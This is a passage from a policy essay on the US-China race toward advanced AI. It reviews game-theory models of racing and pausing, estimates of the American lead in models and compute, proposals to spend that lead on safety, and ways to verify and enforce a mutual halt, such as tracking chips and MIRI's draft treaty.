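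Restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does only if a second racer adds a lot of danger. With *q* at 0.20, *p* must be above about 0.31. If a second racer added no danger, a country facing a racing rival would always do better to race too, unless catastrophe were certain. This weakens the hope that fear alone will make a country stop first. If the rival's project will put everyone at risk anyway, staying out of the race gives up the chance of winning and adds little safety.

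The results also depend on how people value the outcomes. If a catastrophe is scored at −500, restraint becomes the best reply to restraint at a risk of only 1.2 percent. If instead mutual restraint is worth only 1, because a halt would deprive the world of new medicines and growth, the threshold rises to 15 percent. The countries would then even prefer a shared race to a shared halt if the race carried less than about a 3 percent risk. Game theorists call this a deadlock rather than a dilemma because both sides get what they want.

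*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a two-player laboratory game about AI development. Each round on its own is a deadlock, in which mutual restraint leaves both players worse off, because two unsafe players get 2 points each and two safe players get 1. But unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe average 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe average 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping that loss. Mutual caution is therefore better for both once the risk exceeds about 13 percent.

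### How dangerous AI must be for an agreement to hold

The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the writer Hunter Ash both argue that mutual restraint would be unstable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes them at length to disagree with them. Aschenbrenner thinks that even governments that took the danger seriously would fear being "permanently left behind" if they were months late. Ash argues that a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but nobody can build a superintelligence after a rival's has taken over. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

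The post replies with a model in which the winner gains as much as the loser loses and a world where nobody builds is worth zero. If winning is worth *W* and doom is worth −*D*, racing against a rival that holds back is worse than also holding back when the chance of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 percent only if doom is as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

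The reply answers Ash's 50 percent, but not his worry about a rival that builds in secret. Holding back alone is the worst outcome in both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, so a country would still need to know what its rival was doing. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also argues that a leader might value winning far more than the model allows. Someone who expects superintelligence to save him from ageing and death could accept a risk that would horrify his citizens.

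Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar division with a model of two countries that choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to reach artificial general intelligence gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. Let *x* be the chance that a country at the baseline pace still finishes first against an accelerating rival. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

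(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is a country's expected gain from accelerating alone, which is its extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference between first and second place. If the cost exceeds this gain, the game becomes a coordination game, in which both countries can stably keep to the baseline pace. The report's title therefore describes only one of its two results. Because *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, accelerating is always the best reply to an accelerating rival.

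### The number of teams and what they know

Formal models of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works as intended with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

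A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team keeps cutting its precautions as long as the added chance of winning outweighs the added risk that its victory ends in disaster.

If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity therefore raise the risk, while it falls if capability matters more than corner-cutting. The formulas in the paper give these risks when *μ* is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1:

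| What teams know about capability | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing a rival's capability is dangerous because a team that finds its rival close behind has a reason to drop its precautions. Halving enmity reduces the risk with two teams to 19 percent when each team knows only its own capability, and to 23 percent when each knows both.

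Adding teams can also lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five. In most cases, though, the risk in the model is lower with fewer competitors, and the paper recommends encouraging teams to merge.

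Armstrong and colleagues did not design their model to test a halt, and it assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a rival it hates. This assumption makes restraint look less attractive than it might be. Anyone who thinks human extinction is much worse than defeat would need to assign different values to these outcomes.

### "Are we Doomed to an AI Race?"

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, change that scale and ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed. Two of the seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which published the call to prohibit superintelligence.

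The players are two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each decides once whether to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −*C*. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure the authors base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A winner that paused has no such risk. Four variables determine the result:

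- the capability gap between the states, which reflects their computing power, research and wealth
- the winner's advantage *W*, from 0 (the loser is just as well off) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence *C*, which can be greater than the value of winning
- technological uncertainty *σ*, which makes the winner harder to predict

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−gap/*σ*)), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Racing against a paused rival gives a state a boost *b* = 0.15/*σ*. Let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Pausing is its best reply to a paused rival when

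*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*b*))*L* − 1.

It is the best reply to a racing rival when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*b* − 1)*L* − 1.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and *σ* is 0.1. The formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race, which the paper calls Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, which the paper calls Trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which the paper calls Safe Harmony.

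When one state is well ahead, a fourth world, called Subversion, can appear. With a gap of 0.2 and *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it. The paper's formulas make a mutual pause easiest to sustain between equals, because the value of *C* above which the laggard pauses rises from 1.6 to 3.6 as the gap grows from zero to 0.2. This is at odds with the paper's description of racing as most tempting when states are neck and neck. How this applies to the United States and China depends on the size of the lead.

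A smaller prize makes a pause easier. Reducing *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for a mutual pause between equals from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling *σ* has nearly the same effect, because cutting corners then has less influence on who wins.

Roussel and colleagues still think there is limited room for a moratorium, since competition dominates relations between the great powers. They expect that room to grow as leaders become more worried about losing control. They cite the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries acknowledged catastrophic risks from frontier AI in 2023, the AI safety institutes that several governments then founded, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. This evidence is weak, because the declaration obliged nobody to slow down and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The opinion polls in the paper also measure mainly how likely people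 think a catastrophe is, while *C* measures how bad it would be and the model fixes the likelihood at 15 percent. Greater alarm about the likelihood would still help, since the threshold of 1.6 would fall to about 0.6 if racing carried a 30 percent risk.

The word "pause" is also misleading. In this model, a state that pauses still wins 18 percent of the time against an equally capable state that races. If both pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence, and it is perfectly safe. This describes very careful development better than a global halt, under which no state would win while the halt lasted. The paper shows that self-interest does not always require racing, but its thresholds are probably too low for a halt with no end date.

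### When rivals can respond to each other

In these models of rival states, each side decides once, but real developers can watch one another and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means keeping AI level with safety research, so development slows but doesn't stop.

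Let *α* measure how much a firm gains from its own progress, *β* how much it loses from its rival's, and *g* the speed of safety research relative to the firms' top speed. If the risk is the same no matter how far AI gets ahead of safety research, it has two thresholds, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. When the risk is below the lower threshold, firms race and cannot sustain pacing. Between the two, either racing or pacing can last. Above the higher threshold, pacing can last but permanent racing cannot.

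With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at one half, the two values are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at three quarters of the firms' top speed, the values fall to 0.25 and 0.5, because firms give up less by waiting for it. Spending on safety research could therefore make restraint easier to agree on and make AI safer. The model counts only the firms' own losses, so a firm that also cared about everyone else's would have more reason to hold back.

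Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can conceal its progress until it releases a product can build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge made things worse because learning that a competitor is close behind can frighten a developer into cutting corners. Pacing depends on a different kind of knowledge, since a developer has one less reason to race when it learns that its competitor has kept its promise. Inspectors for a mutual halt would therefore ideally report whether developers were complying without revealing how good their methods were.

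*Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops cannot start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. When firms have little trust in each other, they always race until the disaster happens. When they have moderate trust, faster news of whether a rival has stopped can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Once the news travels fast enough, stopping becomes safe again.

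The threat of retaliation may sustain cooperation on AI for only a limited time. In the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. The more likely artificial general intelligence is to arrive in the next round, the weaker this threat becomes, because the game ends when someone builds it and fewer rounds are likely to remain for punishment. An agreement reached early therefore has a better chance than one reached when a breakthrough seems near. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that risks which accumulate during the race could also create conditions for cooperation.

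### Disagreement about the danger

Nobody can measure *p* and *q*, and the leaders of rival countries may estimate them very differently. Suppose that in the illustrative example one government thinks the risks are 5 and 10 percent, while the other thinks they are 15 and 20 percent. The first government sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. The second would hold back if its rival did, but it knows that its rival won't, so it races too, and the less worried government determines the outcome.

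The governments may race even if they agree about the risks. If both think the risks are 15 and 20 percent, but each suspects that the other is less worried, each may put the chance of the other's restraint below the necessary 56 percent. Both then race because of a mistaken belief about the other. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries share the same view of the risks and rewards, and name this as a limitation. They also stress that cooperation requires common knowledge of the danger, which means that each government knows the other is worried, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

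Warnings from a rival are a poor way to create such knowledge. A government that wanted to catch up would have reason to exaggerate the danger, so its rival would discount what it said. Evidence that both sides could check, such as experiments that scientists in each country could repeat, would be harder to dismiss.

Believing that the other side is reckless is even more dangerous. Suppose a leader puts the risk at 15 percent if her own country builds superintelligence first and at 30 percent if the rival does, whether or not there is a race. If she holds back while the rival races, her average result is 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × (−50) = −18.5. If she races too, she finishes first half the time, averaging 1, and second half the time, averaging −18.5, for an overall average of −8.75. Her gain from racing is now 9.75 points instead of 3.75, and she will hold back only if she is at least about 76 percent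 sure that the rival will too. If the rival's leader thinks the same about her, both governments race to protect the world from each other, even though both fear a race.

States also contain leaders and companies whose interests can differ from the country's. A president faces an election within four years and might prefer an economic boom now to a safer world later. A company that stops could lose its investors even if its country would benefit. Roussel and colleagues call these nested games and leave them out of their model, along with any third state that might acquire the means to race. A government can force its own companies to hold back, but its rival also has to believe that the next government will keep doing so. For the United States, that could mean persuading China that a halt would survive a change of president.

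## What a country would lose by stopping alone

The models in the previous section represent defeat in an AI race as a single number. A real country's losses from stopping alone would depend on how far ahead or behind it is, how fast its rival keeps moving, and what the rival could do with a better AI model.

### The American lead

*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who reported in October 2026 that the best Chinese models were only 3 percent behind their American rivals, a record low. Seven weeks later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) warned that the gap could grow to nine months. The two estimates differ mainly because they use different measures.

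The 3 percent comes from LiveBench, a set of test questions on which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index likewise put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March and called the gap "effectively closed", as Business Today (2026) reported. Such percentages don't readily show how long a follower would need to catch up. For example, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores only 16 percent below GPT-5, which came out 29 months later.

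A country considering a halt needs to know how many months separate it from its rivals. For each day from 2023 to December 2025, Epoch AI calculated how long ago the best American model had last scored at the level of the best Chinese model. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

The estimated lag also depends on how one measures it, because developers release models at irregular intervals. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that an analyst can compare a trailing model with the leader's model that scores just above or just below it, or fit smooth curves to both sides' scores. For example, Epoch AI gave 151.6 points to Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April 2026. That score is between those of GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro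 (153.5, November 2025), so the lag is five months measured from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight measured from GPT-5. GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the strongest American models available that April, scored six points higher than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so a six-point gap is also about five months.

A government worried about being overtaken by China needs to know how far behind Chinese models are, whether open or closed. People often confuse this with the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight, but American and French companies publish open models too, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open models had been four months behind closed ones, on average, since January. That is roughly how long it takes for a capability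 to reach everyone, including criminals and small states.

The most recent careful measurement of the gap covers only hacking and cyber defence. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, does as well on Epoch's cyber tests as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware wrongly cites this as a gap in general intelligence. The site's own figure of nine months is an estimate of what the gap may become if Chinese developers lose access to chips and to American models. In August the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, put the lead at four to eight months. A range of four to nine months, with a central estimate of seven, fits these figures reasonably well.

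Even a correct estimate of the American lead soon goes out of date. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, after American companies had released new models. The lead looks small just after a Chinese release and large just before one. These comparisons also leave out most unreleased models that companies use internally. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lead is larger than they show.

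### Computing power and export controls

The United States has a much larger lead in compute than in models. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues studied about 500 machines and found that roughly 75 percent of their computing power was in the United States and 15 percent in China. The data covered only part of the world's supply, and Chinese owners may have been less open about their machines.

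More compute does not always produce a better model. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI used nearly 90 times as much compute to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, yet both models scored about 139. DeepSeek may have used more efficient methods or saved compute by learning from other companies' models.

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese companies responded partly by renting chips in other Asian countries. The US Commerce Department tightened the rules on such rentals in 2026, and Tom's Hardware cites reports that Z.ai then delayed new models while data centres in the region had spare capacity. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that Washington has also repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by allowing some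 sales of Nvidia's H200 chip.

Bloomberg Intelligence doubts that the controls work because China has kept progressing, but nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers could buy any chip. The controls have evidently not kept China far behind for long, and they have given DeepSeek a reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips. They have probably also left Chinese developers with less compute for experiments, a shortage that would matter more if those developers had no American models to follow.

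### How long a lead would last

Suppose a follower is *L* months behind and moves at *s* times the leader's former pace. If the leader stops, the follower closes *s* months of the gap every month and catches up after *L*/*s* months. If the leader instead slows to a fraction *f* of its former pace, the follower catches up after *L*/(*s* − *f*) months if *s* is greater than *f*, and never catches up otherwise.

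If a country with a seven-month lead stops and the follower continues at full pace (*s* = 1), the follower catches up in seven months. Catching up takes fourteen months if the follower moves at half pace, or if the follower keeps its full pace and the leader slows to half speed instead of stopping. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the measured range.

| Lead | Leader stops, *s* = 1.5 | Leader stops, *s* = 1 | Leader stops, *s* = 0.5 | Leader slows to half, *s* = 1 |
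|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.7 months | 4 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 4.7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 14 months |
| 9 months | 6 months | 9 months | 18 months | 18 months |

Even if a leading country paused long enough to use up its whole lead, it would still be level with its rival when it resumed. It would start to fall behind if it paused any longer, or if it needed time to restart its research.

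The United States could stop for a while before anyone overtook it, but China is already seven months behind and would be nineteen months behind if it stopped alone for a year. It could still learn from American models afterwards, as it does now, so it might recover some of that distance quickly.

All of this assumes steady progress. If AI systems take over more of AI research, a follower may cover the same ground faster than the leader did, because it has better tools than the leader had at that stage. In that case, *s* is greater than 1.

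### Whether followers depend on the leader

Much of the disagreement about stopping alone is about *s*. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the American lead is four to eight months, that implies an *s* between one third and two thirds.

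On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models, The Korea Times reported. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on it. Both sides have an interest in their version. American companies, for instance, would rather blame copying than admit that a competitor is good. Better evidence may come as copying gets harder. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and other companies now hide their models' step-by-step reasoning. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is having trouble as a result. If Chinese progress slows over the next year, the AI Futures Project's estimate will look stronger, though tighter chip rules could also explain the slowdown.

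In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, gives other reasons to think that China would be slow without help. She notes that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, and that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but cannot use it for AI without more advanced chips and memory. Its supposed advantage in data is also doubtful. After the initial training on internet text, companies increasingly improve models with specialised data and practice tasks, and the Chinese industry that supplies these is young.

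Bloomberg Intelligence, however, credits China's gains to growing expertise and to skill at getting the most out of domestic chips. Chinese developers could also keep distilling American models after the United States stopped. The best released ones would still be months ahead of China's, so distillation could continue to help until Chinese developers caught up, unless American companies withdrew the models or guarded them better. Published research would remain available too. Losing the leader would therefore hurt Chinese developers most after they caught up, when they would have to work out further advances themselves. That suggests the United States could lose its lead faster than the AI Futures Project expects, but that China might then have trouble getting far ahead.

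Past Chinese progress is an uncertain guide to how fast China would advance if American companies stopped, because it came while those companies were moving at full speed and Chinese developers could learn from them. Between DeepSeek's updated R1 in May 2025 and Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, the scores of Chinese models in Epoch AI's table rose at 10.5 points a year, three quarters of the frontier's pace. If the starting point is instead an Alibaba model from July 2025, the rate is about 8 points a year, a little over half the frontier's pace.

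Dependence also affects how long a lead lasts when the leader slows without stopping, because the follower still has new models to copy. Let *a* be the share of the follower's speed that doesn't depend on the leader, and suppose that the rest rises and falls with the leader's speed. If the follower has been keeping a constant distance and the leader slows to a fraction *f* of its former speed, the follower's speed becomes *a* + (1 − *a*)*f* of that former speed, and it closes a lead of *L* months in *L*/(*a*(1 − *f*)) months. With a lead of seven months and the AI Futures Project's estimate that the follower would catch up a year after a complete stop, *a* is about 0.58. If the leader slowed to half speed instead, the follower would take two years to catch up.

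### What a few months are worth

At its recent pace, the frontier advances about eight points on the Epoch index in seven months, a gap Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A country with the older model would be at a disadvantage, but a much smaller one than that of a tribe without muskets.

A lead of a few months probably matters soonest in hacking. A country whose model finds software flaws that other models miss can break into foreign systems, or repair its own before anyone else finds the holes. By Barry's measure, American defenders have about half a year before an open model can do the same. If the United States stopped and China did not, that warning time would shrink, and Chinese hackers could eventually have new tools that American defenders lack. Intrusions can also stay hidden, and Rendall and colleagues worry that a government might enter a military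 confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised.

The largest military fear is that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work so well that nuclear weapons no longer deter. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts, and expects that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others think spies would soon copy any breakthrough. Armies are also slow to buy and adopt new technology, so one that used last year's model well could be better off than one still negotiating a contract for this year's.

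The same holds for the economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain from a general-purpose technology mainly by spreading it widely. He says the United States overtook Britain because it trained many more engineers to use new machinery, even though Germany was ahead in some of the science. If AI is similar, a country could stop developing new models for some months and lose little, as long as its companies kept finding uses for existing ones. It would still lose some customers to foreign products. Cheap Chinese models are already gaining users, although China's AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported by The Business Times.

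People who think a lead could be decisive, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, expect an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. If progress became ten times faster, a country seven months behind would trail by about 80 points on the Epoch index, more than three times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Ding's evidence comes from technologies that did not improve themselves, so it cannot rule this out. But nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and factories, laboratories and armies would still need time to make use of faster software. How much a country would lose by stopping alone therefore depends heavily on when it stops. A pause of a few months today would probably do limited harm to the United States, but the harm from the same pause in the middle of an intelligence explosion might be irreversible. The danger of losing control of the technology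 would also be greatest then.

### Races played out as games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which people act out an AI race. Teams play governments and AI companies and decide what to research and which policies to adopt, while facilitators work out the consequences.

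Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity was also critical, which fits the worry that a lead matters little if a rival can steal it. The exercise is better at revealing problems that players had not thought of than at measuring how likely those problems are, because the facilitators' beliefs about AI shape what happens and no comparison group played under different assumptions.

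Another risk is that a country that stopped alone and then lost its lead might resume in a hurry, with fewer precautions than before. In the two-player laboratory game mentioned in the previous section, falling behind drove unsafe development, as the paper's title states.

### Spending a lead without losing it

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed using the American lead for safety while keeping some of it. The proposals would apply to American companies whether or not China responded.

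| Option | Rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve customers | They could stockpile training data for later |
| Compute quotas | At least 70 percent of compute serves customers and 25 percent goes to published safety research | Safety research can also make models more capable |
| Older models for research | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
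| Risk ceiling | Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, which must stay below a limit | The estimates are subjective, and companies will put pressure on the assessors |

The group would start with the pause as a stopgap, then adopt either the quotas or the rule about older models, and introduce the risk ceiling once there were assessors able to run it. Under the quotas, companies would have to publish their safety research, with some exceptions. A company that secretly used its safety compute to improve its models would be funding research that its competitors could read. Chinese companies could read it too, which is one reason the group does not recommend that the United States publish all its AI research while slowing down alone.

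To show how a risk ceiling might work, AI Futures Project supposes that a race at full speed would carry a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover, and that careful use of the lead could reduce this to about 40 percent. With three leading companies, it arrives at a limit of roughly 1 percent per company per month, which gives a total risk of about 42 percent over eighteen months. The group admits that this is an enormous risk to permit, but thinks it is what the United States could achieve alone without falling behind China. People who find it unacceptable have a strong reason to want an international agreement. The percentages are the group's guesses, however, and someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely would see much less to gain from using the lead to proceed carefully.

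Slowing down might even protect America's lead. American companies cannot yet keep their models safe from a determined foreign government, so a race could end with China stealing each new system soon after it was ready. If the companies improved their security while they slowed development, they might be further ahead of China when the most powerful systems arrived.

The plan depends on speeding up again before China takes the lead. Officials would need a good idea of what Chinese developers had, including unreleased models. If officials believed the lead was seven months when it was four, and stopped for seven, China could be three months ahead before they noticed. Slowing to half speed would leave more room for such mistakes. Either way, the group thinks acting alone can gain at most about a year, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

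Dario Amodei also accepts that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down, and he wants to make it as large as possible first. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer. She concludes that anxiety about China could turn "get ahead first" into a permanent excuse for not slowing down. Fear of a hidden Chinese advantage has some basis, since DeepSeek surprised many people in January 2025. But a government that intends to use its lead to slow down could say beforehand how large the lead must be before companies slow down, and how far it must shrink before they speed up again. Without such thresholds, companies may never pause, even if the lead grows.

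### The dangers of not stopping

A country has to weigh what it would lose by stopping against what it risks by racing. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues named three dangers of a race to superintelligence.

The first risk of a race is losing it. At most one side can win, and the United States cannot be sure it will. The second is war. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might let computers decide when to launch. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could believe they would win. A government might attack if it thought its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage, though the paper gives two reasons to doubt this. Leaders may not take superintelligence seriously, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous. The paper describes a crisis over Taiwan, where factories make much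 of the world's supply of advanced chips, as a more familiar way for the rivalry to turn into war.

The third danger is losing control of the AI. Besides the familiar pressure to cut corners, the paper warns of secrecy, which makes it harder for scientists in the two countries to work together on safety. Aschenbrenner sees the same danger but concludes that the United States should race, so that it has months to spare for safety work near the end. The paper replies that this assumes China would not attack first and that an American government would actually use that time for safety.

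Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of a race almost entirely to people associated with the United States. If they are right, a unilateral pause would be less dangerous, since a rival that is not seeking domination has less reason to exploit one. But Chinese companies can still close a gap of seven months by continuing to make better products, whether or not their government wants superintelligence, and the government might change its mind once those companies were ahead.

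## Whether a mutual halt could be checked and enforced

A country that stops AI development alone knows that its rivals can carry on. If it stops under an agreement but cannot verify that its rivals are complying, it may be stopping alone without knowing it.

Verification also lets an honest government prove that it is complying. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who co-wrote a proposal for a halt, argues in an interview with Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, that neither side will make a deal if it cannot show the other that it is keeping its word. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly suggests that trusted and confidential checks could reduce the risk of escalation between states.

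Checks on a halt have to detect a violation before it succeeds. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas over four to six months. A project of that size is hard to hide, so most proposals for verifying a halt begin with the chips.

### The chip supply chain

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the equipment for producing them.

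| Stage | Main suppliers | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors for the most advanced printing machines | Zeiss | Germany |
| The machines themselves | ASML | Netherlands |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel some way behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia and a few competitors | Mostly United States |

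The narrowest point is lithography, the step that prints a circuit onto a silicon wafer. ASML's best machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin to produce extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength can draw very fine lines. Glass lenses would absorb this light, so the machines focus it with mirrors, and only Zeiss makes mirrors smooth enough. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. According to *Building the Pause Button*, a page by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, each machine costs about $200 million, needs a Dutch government permit for export, and has a remote kill switch. Shutting the machines down would stop the supply of new chips but would not affect the chips already in data centres.

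China is trying to build its own supply chain. Fithian says it can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. In an analysis published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. The figure for the United States in the same estimate is 6.89 million, which includes chips that American companies design and Taiwanese factories make. China therefore could not replace foreign chips soon.

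Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. A handful of factories make nearly all new chips, and new ways of making them have historically taken decades to mature. Existing chips are spread across many owners and countries, and smuggled chips have no sales records. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, but even a small untracked share could be enough for a dangerous training run.

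### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published it as a complete draft treaty with a commentary.

1. The United States and China form a coalition and run it through an executive council, which other powerful states can join later. Keeping the council small makes the rules easier to change.
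2. Members ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
3. Members find the AI chips that already exist, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and their intelligence agencies. They also track every new chip from the factory.
4. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to move to a monitored facility. Inspectors there check that the owners are running existing models rather than training new ones.
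5. Members ban research that leads towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify. They check on researchers through interviews and whistleblowers.
6. Countries that stay outside face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If these fail, the coalition disrupts their projects.

The limit on unmonitored chips helps enforce the limit on training. An H100 running at half its maximum speed in a low-precision format performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the legal maximum. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in five months, more than a thousand times that maximum.

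The ban is strict by today's standards. People could keep using models like DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download, but nobody could train another with as much compute (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same compute.

A halt between the United States and China would soon need to include other countries. Scher and colleagues think a halt that bound only those two would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They expect the two could persuade nearly all other countries to join by offering security and access to AI for permitted uses.

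MIRI does not expect governments to sign such an agreement soon. Its plan includes a staged version that starts from the present situation and adds obligations until the full agreement is in force. Scher and colleagues also admit that the agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry, risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections and give authoritarian governments some new opportunities. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is far more dangerous, but a reader who thinks the danger is much lower could reasonably refuse to accept them.

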